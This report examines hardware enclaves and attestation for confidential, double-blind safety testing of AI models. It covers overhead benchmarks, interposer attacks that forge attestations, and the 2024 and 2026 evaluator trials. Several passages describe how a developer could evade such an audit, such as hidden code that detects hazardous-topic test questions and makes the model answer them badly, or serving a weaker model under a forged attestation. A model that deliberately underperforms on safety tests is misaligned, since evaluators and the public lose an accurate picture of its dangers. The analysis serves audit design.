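This would not help North if the program inside the enclave sent the questions to A. North therefore needs to know exactly which software is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. A common method keeps a running hash, where ‖ means joining two values together:

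M(new) = H(M(old) ‖ H(next layer))

Changing any layer changes every later value of M, so the final value identifies the whole stack. It is called a measurement.

The chip puts the measurements in a report and signs it. This signed report, called the attestation, should also contain a nonce, which is a random number that North has just chosen, and a public key that the enclave created when it started. Without the nonce, the cloud host could save a report from an enclave running the correct software and present it later while running different software. North encrypts its questions with the public key so that only this enclave can read them, even though they travel through the host's network.

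A careless verifier can still accept an attestation it should reject. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says the nonce and the public key are both optional in its Nitro Enclaves system. An enclave started in debug mode also produces an attestation, but all its measurements are zeroes, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*. North would accept that attestation if it checked the signature without comparing the measurements with the values it expected.

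North also has to know where those expected values come from. A measurement alone shows that the enclave is running a fixed piece of software, but not what that software does. With reproducible builds, developers publish the source code and compile it in a way that always produces exactly the same file, so anyone can rebuild the file and compare its hash with the measurement. North could leave this check to South or an auditor, and one honest rebuilder who published a mismatch would be enough to expose a substitution. The method cannot be used to check the processor's own firmware, the lowest layer of software, because chip makers keep it closed. North can at least reject old versions, since the chip cannot misreport which version it is running.

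Large models also need GPUs, which cannot read a CPU enclave's memory directly. On the H100, the driver inside the enclave encrypts the data and places it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. The GPU's own memory is not encrypted. Hardware firewalls protect it, and it sits in the same package as the GPU chip, a placement NVIDIA considers secure against everyday physical attack tools.

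The GPU produces its own attestation report. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, describe an online service that checks it. The service fetches NVIDIA's reference measurements, verifies the signatures, compares the report with those measurements and returns a signed verdict.

### Who has to be trusted

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to see the data. This assumption is reasonable if they are separate companies with little to gain from cheating a customer. But it offers no protection on Nitro, where AWS both runs the cloud and signs the reports about it. AWS says the root of trust in Nitro is its own hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones).

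Even an independent chip maker has to keep its certification keys safe, because anyone who stole them could certify a fake enclave as genuine. The chip maker is also one more company that a foreign government might compel to cooperate.

The software inside the enclave needs just as much trust. A flaw in any layer, or an ordinary feature that someone forgot to remove, could reveal everything. For example, if the enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after North had checked the attestation.

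If North relies on someone else to check the report, it has to trust them too. NVIDIA also lets customers check GPU reports on their own equipment, but the customers' list of revoked certificates may then be out of date. In a double-blind test of Google's model in Google's cloud, Google's own services verified the attestation.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists software attacks and basic physical attacks among the threats the company's enclaves are meant to resist. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, the latter because whoever controls the machine can always switch it off.

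### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned these mechanisms into a complete procedure for testing a model. Their design, from the University of Cambridge, has six security goals:

1. **Model verifiability.** The attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
2. **Audit verifiability.** The result is tied to an approved version of the test.
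3. **Confidentiality.** The weights and the test data stay secret.
4. **Transparency.** Hashes of the enclave software, model and test are public, and others can verify how the software was built.
5. **Statelessness.** Nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
6. **Output verifiability.** A user can check that a reply came from the audited model.

The design assumes two adversaries. A network adversary can intercept, change or forge messages between the parties. A physical and privileged adversary controls the machine and can take snapshots of its memory, return the virtual machine to an earlier state or look for side channels (indirect clues, such as how long an operation takes).

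If A and North used the design, the procedure would have these steps:

1. **Preparation.** A sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which compresses it by storing each weight in fewer bits. The enclave returns the smaller model to A and publishes an attestation linking the hashes of the two versions. A can skip this step if the full model fits.
2. **Audit.** A and North each check a new enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system. It publishes one overall score, with an attestation, in a public log.
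3. **Use.** A loads the model into another enclave, which shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score.

The last step would give North the proof it wanted that A sells the model it submitted for testing. It would also require A to serve its customers from enclaves, which is a much bigger commitment than running one test in them.

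The published protocols are a sketch. Schnabl and colleagues say the protocols leave out the replacement of old keys and replay prevention, so the pseudocode has no nonce. In the audit step's pseudocode, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although the text describes an attestation that binds all three. A working version would have to sign the score as well. Otherwise, someone could publish a genuine attestation next to a false score. The design also does not stop customers from extracting information about the model by asking it questions.

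The preparation step proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. If compression made A's model worse at biology, a test of the compressed version would understate the danger of the original.

### The prototype

The researchers built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, compressed to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (checks for toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary cloud processors and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

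| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU. That figure matches the cost ratio between four ordinary cores and the GPU ($2.61 to $0.12), but the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 to $0.12).

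Very little of this difference comes from the enclave's encryption. With the same number of cores, the model ran only 10% slower inside the enclave than outside. The price doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine and could use only half of its cores. Changing from a GPU to an ordinary processor made the model 99 times slower, by far the largest effect.

Even so, the prototype is much faster than encryption alone. North's 1,000 questions with 200-token answers would take about 30 hours at 1.84 tokens a second and cost $11.60, not counting the time to process the questions. At the speed *TRUCE* gives for MPC, a model of similar size would take 28 days.

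On MMLU, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower in the enclave than the 16-bit version did on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compressed model's lower precision and a different context size. Some of the lost marks were for answers that the grading program could not read, and the enclave's score was 57.4% with those answers excluded. A drop of this size could move a model across a danger threshold.

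*Confidential LLM Inference* also found that enclaves slowed newer processors only slightly. Llama-2 models ran less than 10% slower in Intel's enclaves when they fitted on one processor, though TDX slowed them by 12–24% when they were spread over two. For small batches of prompts, renting a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as using a CPU enclave. An institute testing a small safety classifier may therefore not need a GPU.

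### Larger models and several GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU version could reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements are much lower, although they vary widely. Trask and colleagues put the overhead for the H100 at under 5% and cite a 2023 NVIDIA article, but the article gives no overall percentage. According to the article, the GPU computes at full speed, but data passes between it and the CPU at only about 4 gigabytes a second because the CPU has to encrypt it.

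Early benchmarks roughly supported the low figure. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found an overhead below 7% for most typical prompts and almost none for larger models and longer texts. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured 4–8% on an H100.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, got worse results on the type of Google machine that the double-blind trial used. Total throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B and by 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B in confidential mode. They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the loss by the lower throughput in confidential mode. Those percentages are the extra capacity a provider would need to serve the same customers.

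The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU, not from the GPU's arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that large matrix products on NVIDIA's newer B300 ran at 99.8% of their normal speed in confidential mode. However, each encrypted transfer adds a fixed delay, and transfers that normally overlap have to wait for each other. Programs that make many small transfers therefore slow down most. Performance losses ranged from 1% to 28% depending on the workload, and changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of the worse cases.

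*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a slowdown with the same cause. On a B200, each command from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer than usual. A popular program for running language models sent about 185 commands per step of text generation, which lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. In a simplified test, bundling all of a step's commands into one reduced the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times.

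| Source | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15% and 17% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Five models with 26–120 billion parameters | 1–28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1.5% |
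| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 3% |

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports similar figures for an even larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, which lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its throughput on a B300 server with adapted software. NVIDIA sells the chips, but Asad and Grunseid's results for MiniMax-M2.7 make its figures plausible. With standard software, the loss will probably be more than 2%.

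The percentage overhead is also higher when answers are short. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% with answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% with answers of 2,048. The GPUs have to exchange a lot of encrypted data while the model reads the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. Multiple-choice tests are therefore likely to have a high percentage overhead, though they take little compute to run.

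These percentages matter little for a single test. At the GPU speed in the Cambridge experiment, North's 1,000 written answers would take about 17 minutes, and losing 17% of that speed would add three or four minutes. The overhead matters more if A has to serve all its customers from enclaves to prove which model it sells. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures, A might then need a fifth more GPUs.

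Loading models takes longer too, which could slow an institute that tests several developers' models on one machine. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models were repeatedly swapped in and out of an H100, throughput was 45–70% higher without the protection. Better software can remove much of the delay. Yin and Wang reduced the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model on a B300 from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds.

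Schnabl and colleagues did not think using several GPUs was an option in 2025. NVIDIA has since released a mode that puts eight H100 or H200 GPUs in one enclave, though the company says this mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, encrypt that traffic. Eight B200s together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each.

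Using more GPUs also means trusting more software. On the B300 servers that Yin and Wang examined, a program under the host's control decides how data travels between the GPUs. Customers can check the GPUs' attestations, but they can't verify that program or the routes it has set. For models too big for one server, confidential mode also blocks the direct transfers that normally connect GPUs in different machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow a model down.

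### Repeating the test on different chips

If A and North do not want to rely on one chip maker, they can run the same audit on enclaves from several. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this strengthens trust in the result but weakens secrecy. Anyone who doubts one maker's attestation can rely on another's, but every enclave receives the weights and questions in readable form, so a single broken enclave can leak both.

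Suppose each maker's enclave has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others. With one enclave, the chance of a forged result and the chance of a leak are both 5%. With three, an attacker would have to break all of them to forge every attestation, a chance of 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But the chance that at least one is broken, and can leak the secrets, rises to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

Enclaves can also return different results when nobody has tampered with them. The same compressed model got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in the three runs on ordinary processors, because it generated text partly at random. A and North would have to remove the randomness or agree in advance how large a difference to accept.

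As a compromise, the parties could run the secret questions on one maker's enclave and a less sensitive set on the others. If the scores on the less sensitive set agreed, North would have some evidence that the first enclave was working properly, and only one machine would hold the secret questions. A would gain nothing from this, because its weights would still have to go to every machine.

The makers are also less independent than the calculation assumes. A large model would probably run on NVIDIA GPUs whether the CPU came from Intel or AMD. A flaw in the GPU's protection could affect both machines, so a second CPU maker would add little assurance about the result.

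## Laboratory attacks on hardware enclaves

The 5% chance of a broken enclave was an invented figure, but researchers have broken real enclaves with cheap equipment. In autumn 2025, two university teams published three attacks on the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. In each attack, someone who already controls the server's software inserts an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and carries the data travelling between them.

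### Three attacks in autumn 2025

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Georgia Tech and Purdue |
| Enclaves attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
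| Main loss on Intel machines | Contents of protected memory | A key that signs attestations | A key that certifies attestations |

SGX, Intel's older kind of enclave, protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine. According to Intel, Battering RAM could read and change SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven describes Battering RAM as a sequel to BadRAM, a 2024 attack that Intel and AMD had fixed in software.

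The WireTap researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes just by observing memory traffic, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves. They used a forged attestation to join the test version of another blockchain, Secret Network, and received the secret seed that its machines share.

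Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this to current hardware in *TEE.fail*. They report that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They took the key from a fifth-generation Xeon server that had all of Intel's updates and its highest trust status. The Ritual developer puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

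North would find a valid signature on an attestation forged with this key, and would send its questions to an unprotected machine.

The theft also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, although the researchers did not break the GPU. A GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode somewhere, so the customer relies on the CPU enclave to confirm that the test is using that GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and presented a real GPU report from a different computer, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running the work without any protection.

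AMD's newest processors can hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but this did not protect against someone monitoring the memory modules directly. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside an AMD enclave.

### Repeated data and old data

All three attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The encrypted data *c* depends on a key *K*, the memory address *a* and the original data *m*:

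c = Enc(*K*, *a*, *m*)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, *c* is the same both times. Suppose an enclave stores a model's answers to North's multiple-choice questions at one address, each replacing the last. The four options would produce four different values of *c*. An observer couldn't decrypt these values but could see which questions had the same answer. An observer who also knew the answers to a few questions could work out many of the others.

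Encrypting with a value that changes on every write would prevent this, because the same answer would look different each time it was encrypted. Intel's SGX for personal computers worked this way, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues explain that the server design omits this protection in order to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A model with 400 billion parameters takes about 200 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, so the older design would be of little use for testing a model that size.

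Server memory also lacks protection against replay. The processor can decrypt the data it reads but can't check whether the data is the latest version. If an enclave raised its count of solved tasks from 3 to 12 and an attacker kept the old encrypted value in place, the enclave would read 3 and continue running.

### The chip makers' reply

Intel said the first two attacks were outside the scope of protection it had stated in 2021. It said its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against tampering or replay. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts physical attacks out of scope and announces no plans for a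 fix.

Existing chips will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor after sale.

The makers published these limits in advance, but customers often buy enclaves to protect data from the company that runs the server, and that company can open the server. Chuang and colleagues call this a gap between the threat model and actual use, because the makers rely on the operator for physical security. NVIDIA's exclusion of "sophisticated physical attacks" is also hard to apply to attacks using second-hand equipment that hobbyists could assemble.

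### Further attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes a server's memory keep old data. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. This one runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack needs only software.

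On a fully updated Intel TDX machine, the researchers read the memory of someone else's enclave, then restored it, leaving its attestation status unchanged. They also gave their own enclave the measurement of a trusted one, so a program with a back door could pass as North's approved test program. The optional integrity mode that Intel had recommended against attacks like Battering RAM prevents the memory read but not the forged measurement. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack had a more limited effect on AMD's enclaves and that both makers again called it out of scope.

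Other attacks in 2026 needed no hardware. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) acknowledges research showing that a malicious cloud host could infer data from how an enclave's programs use memory. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance. For a test, that would mean checking the software that runs the model as well as the enclave around it.

Two attacks on AMD, Skyfall and Mior, followed in November. According to Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, both let a host read protected virtual machines, and Mior can also change their memory and fake the attestation. Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor, while Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the computer. According to the researchers' page, *SKYFALL*, AMD assigned a CVE to Skyfall. An enclave is supposed to resist a hostile hypervisor,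 so the chip makers can't dismiss attacks of this kind as they did the interposer attacks.

### When the host has a stake in the test

These attacks matter most when the host wants something inside the enclave. If A runs the test in its own data centre, North's questions are at risk, because A's engineers have no guards to get past and can take as long as they like. They could extract a key from a different server in a laboratory, without touching the one used for the test, and use it to forge an attestation that would let A read the questions. The forged attestation could also contain the hash of the model that A sells while a weaker model answers the questions, so North could not rely on it to check which model took the test.

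If North hosts, A's weights are at risk instead. A can't replace a stolen model as easily as North can write new questions, so A has a good reason to refuse.

Trask and colleagues describe a double-blind trial in which Google hosted the test of its own model on an Intel TDX machine. The TEE.fail attack had defeated attestation on this type of machine, so the attestation alone could not have ruled out interference by Google, though this is not evidence that Google interfered.

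A large cloud company has strong reasons not to cheat. An interposer attack in a working data centre would involve several people, any of whom might talk. The Ritual developer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's enclave firmware, arguing that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". Glaze thinks it is a mistake to use enclaves to avoid trusting the host, and sees their value in making it too expensive for authorities to force the host to disclose customers' data. A small team may fear exposure less if it works for a developer that needs one good test result and can use its own server.

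### Choosing and guarding the host

The simplest remedy is to use a host that gains nothing from the questions or the weights. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are poorly suited because they all develop AI models. Smaller firms such as OVH rent out servers with TDX. But even a neutral host could face the risks that De Meulemeester and colleagues point out: a technician or contractor could install an interposer, someone could tamper with the server before delivery, or a government could compel access.

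A guarded building keeps most outsiders away. According to the Ritual developer, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security, and *TEE Anchor* also describes such sites as more resistant. These measures do less against an employee who is allowed near the server and needs only 15 minutes to carry out an attack.

North also has to make sure its questions go to the guarded building. An ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of chip, but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research into diversion attacks, in which a customer verifies a legitimate server but ends up sending encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attacks.

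### Proving where the machine is

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) proposes combining the enclave's attestation with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how the cloud machine started. The design checks that both reports come from the same physical machine, so an attacker can't pair a good report from one computer with work done on another.

Under a different plan from Intel, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, a server's owner signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A separate industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, verifies machines in person. When the Ritual developer's post appeared, Intel had not released the tools for its scheme, and the alliance offered only these in-person checks. Microsoft's Azure already signed a statement that a machine was running in its cloud. Google did so for Confidential Space, its service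 for running customers' programs in enclaves, but not for ordinary confidential virtual machines.

A signed location is reassuring only if the company at that location can be trusted. If A is the host, the signature proves that the server is where A's staff can reach it. A reader of the post objected that its advice amounted to giving up on enclaves and trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The developer replied that physical custody is exactly what those companies can provide, but conceded that governments could still pressure them. Even then, the enclave makes spying harder for other customers and for remote administrators.

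Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, a list of individual processors known to be in safe places. Visiting every machine would be impractical for a large cloud service, but one test may need only one server. A and North could inspect that server together, record its processor's identity, and accept attestations only from that chip. They would still need to know that nobody had copied the chip's key before the inspection.

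### New keys and short runs

Replacing the keys can help with that last problem. Under Intel's planned scheme, the owner could reset a processor to give it a new identity, which would invalidate the owner's endorsement of the old one. A key stolen earlier would then be useless against a customer who required a current endorsement. The reset would not fix the memory encryption, so someone who regained access to the server could steal the new key too.

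*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed for attestation keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A firmware update that produces a new key from the same seed offers little protection against an attacker who has the seed.

Another precaution is to start an enclave just before the test and destroy it afterwards. North's 1,000 written answers would take only about 17 minutes on a GPU, which leaves an intruder little time to begin an attack. Destroying the enclave also protects the secrets from later attacks, provided that no readable copy remains. But a short run gives little protection from a dishonest host, which could install the interposer the day before or use a key it had stolen months earlier.

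## Trials between developers and outside evaluators, 2024 and 2026

In 2024 and 2026, a developer and an outside evaluator tested an AI model together in an enclave. The first trial used a model and questions that anyone could download. The second used a company's real weights and prompts that had never been given to a model, but the company also owned the cloud used for the trial. Both trials ran on PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. PySyft lets one organisation run code on another's data without seeing the data, once the data's owner has approved the code.

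### A rehearsal with public material

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 trial, which OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions.

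Anthropic and the institute each set up a server, called a Datasite, on their own machines to hold their material and control its use. The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The test then went as follows:

1. Each side put two versions of its material on its Datasite, the real one and a mock version with the same format but invented content.
2. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions. The researcher submitted it with rules about what the code could take in, what it could give out and how it could run.
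3. Both organisations reviewed the code and the rules, and signed them. They could also check the enclave's attestation.
4. The Datasites sent the real model and questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the code, released the result to the researcher, deleted what was left and shut down.

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, computing the result and sending it back took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. This machine time doesn't indicate how long a real evaluation would take, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and there were only five questions. The human time is probably a minimum, because nobody on the call had confidential information at risk, and the 28 minutes exclude setting up the servers and getting permission from each organisation's lawyers and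 security staff.

The researcher in the trial could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The participants also had to deal with a lot of technical detail, and asked for something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that larger tests could leak information through the timing of messages between GPUs.

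In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed its main goal of having two organisations protect things they really wanted to keep secret.

### Approving code that is partly hidden

In the 2024 trial, each side could read every line of code before approving it. A developer with a secret model would be reluctant to allow that, because the inference code (the program that uses the weights to turn a prompt into a reply) shows how the model is built. Evaluators may want to hide their grading code too. But if North approved code it had not read, that code could send North's questions to A.

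Trask and colleagues propose a way around this in *Double Blind Evals*. Even a secret program consists largely of ordinary operations from public libraries like PyTorch, such as adding two tables of numbers. The secret is how the developer combines them. A could therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code and have a tool called syft-restrict check that they call only functions on an agreed allowlist. The allowlist excludes any function that could send data out of the enclave.

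Suppose one of A's secret steps multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds another table and replaces negative numbers with zero. North would see a redacted block and a signed statement that everything in it is on the allowlist. North would know that the block can't open a network connection, but not what it computes.

An allowlist limits where data can go, but puts much weaker limits on what the code does with it. A could hide a few lines that detect a question about viruses and make the model answer it badly, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Those lines would need only comparisons and arithmetic. In principle, hidden code could also take slightly longer on some questions than others, so a host that timed the responses could learn something about the questions.

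Hidden code from the evaluator is harder to make safe, because the evaluator usually receives the output. Using only multiplication and addition, the code could copy one of A's weights into a number that looks like a score, since a 16-bit weight fits into five digits. Trask and colleagues want the evaluator's allowlist to exclude functions that could leak the model, but such a list seems unlikely to work if it still permits arithmetic. A would do better to insist on reading the code that produces the final score, or to limit the score to two digits and the number of runs to one.

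### Testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Isaac and colleagues announced the second trial on 27 August 2026. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had been generally available for a year. Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI.

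The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* reports more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers wrote them under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even with the working groups that defined the hazards.

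Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions. For an ordinary language model, it may be enough to name a standard interface.
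5. Each party uploads its secret material and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with the statement from syft-restrict about the redacted parts, and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

Both approvals come before the run, so a developer can refuse a test but can't wait to see the score before deciding whether to release it.

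For the Gemini trial, Google streamed the model's weights into an enclave on its own cloud, on a machine with Intel TDX and a single H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and graded the replies. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies, so it had to trust AVERI's grades. Under the design in *Attestable Audits*, code that both sides had approved would have graded the replies inside the enclave, which works only if a program can do the grading.

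Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated the same model separately. It used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 trial with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased AILuminate prompts |
| Processor and GPU | AMD with SEV-SNP, H100 | Intel with TDX, H100 |
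| Cloud host | Microsoft | Google |
| Services that verified the attestation | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's | Google's |
| Could the evaluator inspect all the model's code? | Yes | No |
| Who received the results | The researcher who started the run | AVERI |
| Published timing | 28 minutes 3 seconds | None |

The 2024 trial had no confidential material to protect, but Microsoft was a better host than Google was in 2026 because it owned neither the model nor the questions. Google owned the model, the machine and the service that verified the machine.

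### What AVERI could not check

The allowlist did not cover all of Google's code. Full coverage would have required engineers to rebuild Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from parts in open-source libraries, and the partners decided this was too much work for the project. Some proprietary code therefore ran in the enclave, and AVERI could not inspect it or confirm what it could call. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew this and accepted it.

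This is the most serious of the gaps, because the allowlist was supposed to assure AVERI that hidden code could not send AVERI's prompts elsewhere. The attestation could not provide that assurance, since it doesn't show what the code does. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network, but a program using one can still open a network connection unless something else prevents it.

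AVERI also could not rebuild the operating system, Google's Confidential Space, to confirm its measurement. The source code is public, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody without them can reproduce it exactly. The trial therefore fell short of the reproducible builds that *Double Blind Evals* itself describes.

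The firmware that starts the virtual machine, which runs below the operating system, has a similar problem. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, examined an early version of the same type of Google machine. CENSUS could check the firmware's measurement with a Google tool, but Google did not publish the firmware's source code. CENSUS also found that the GPU's attestation covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver that loads it, so a customer has to verify the driver through the CPU's attestation.

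Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google Cloud's documentation lists Intel, AMD and NVIDIA as endorsers, which vouch for what their chips can do, and gives Google as its example of a verifier, which decides whether the report is acceptable.

None of the seven steps checks that the weights in the enclave match the weights that serve Google's customers, which is the assurance North wants from A. AVERI could have sent harmless prompts to both models and compared the answers, but a developer that cheated carefully could have made the models agree on those prompts.

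### Could Google have acted alone?

Trask and colleagues claim that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude, and this holds fairly well for the chip maker. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive the keys that certify its processors, so it could sign a false attestation on its own. But to exploit this, Intel would have needed AVERI to send its prompts to a machine Intel controlled, which Intel could not have arranged without Google's help or an attack on the network.

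The setup protected the prompts poorly against Google, which could have reached them by itself in several ways. It could have changed the code that AVERI could not inspect, signed an altered build of the operating system, or had its verification service approve an enclave that should have failed. Google's staff also had physical access to the machines, and Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker needs nothing more to forge attestations from this kind of enclave. None of these methods would have required cooperation from Intel or NVIDIA.

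Google commissioned a security review of Confidential Space, *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), which examined an arrangement where Intel's service verified the attestation and Amazon stored the confidential data. The review found no major vulnerabilities and concluded that the arrangement removed the need to trust Google implicitly. A rogue employee in Intel's verification service could not have broken the arrangement's security without a counterpart at Google, whereas both could work for Google if its own service were the verifier.

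Google would still have had some influence over the result even with a separate verifier, because Intel's service compared each measurement with reference values that Google had signed. An insider who changed those values could have made altered firmware look genuine. Pey and colleagues list signature checks and an audit trail as the existing defences, and suggest requiring several people to approve every change. CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's service, and advises customers to check the measurements themselves instead of relying on the service's result.

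Google offers Intel's service to customers who want the host and the verifier to be different companies. Google Cloud described it as available for Confidential Space on its C3 machines, but the trial used an A3, the type with an H100. The hardware did not prevent a more independent check, because CENSUS had verified an A3 through Intel and NVIDIA by April 2025. CENSUS used an ordinary confidential virtual machine, however, rather than Confidential Space.

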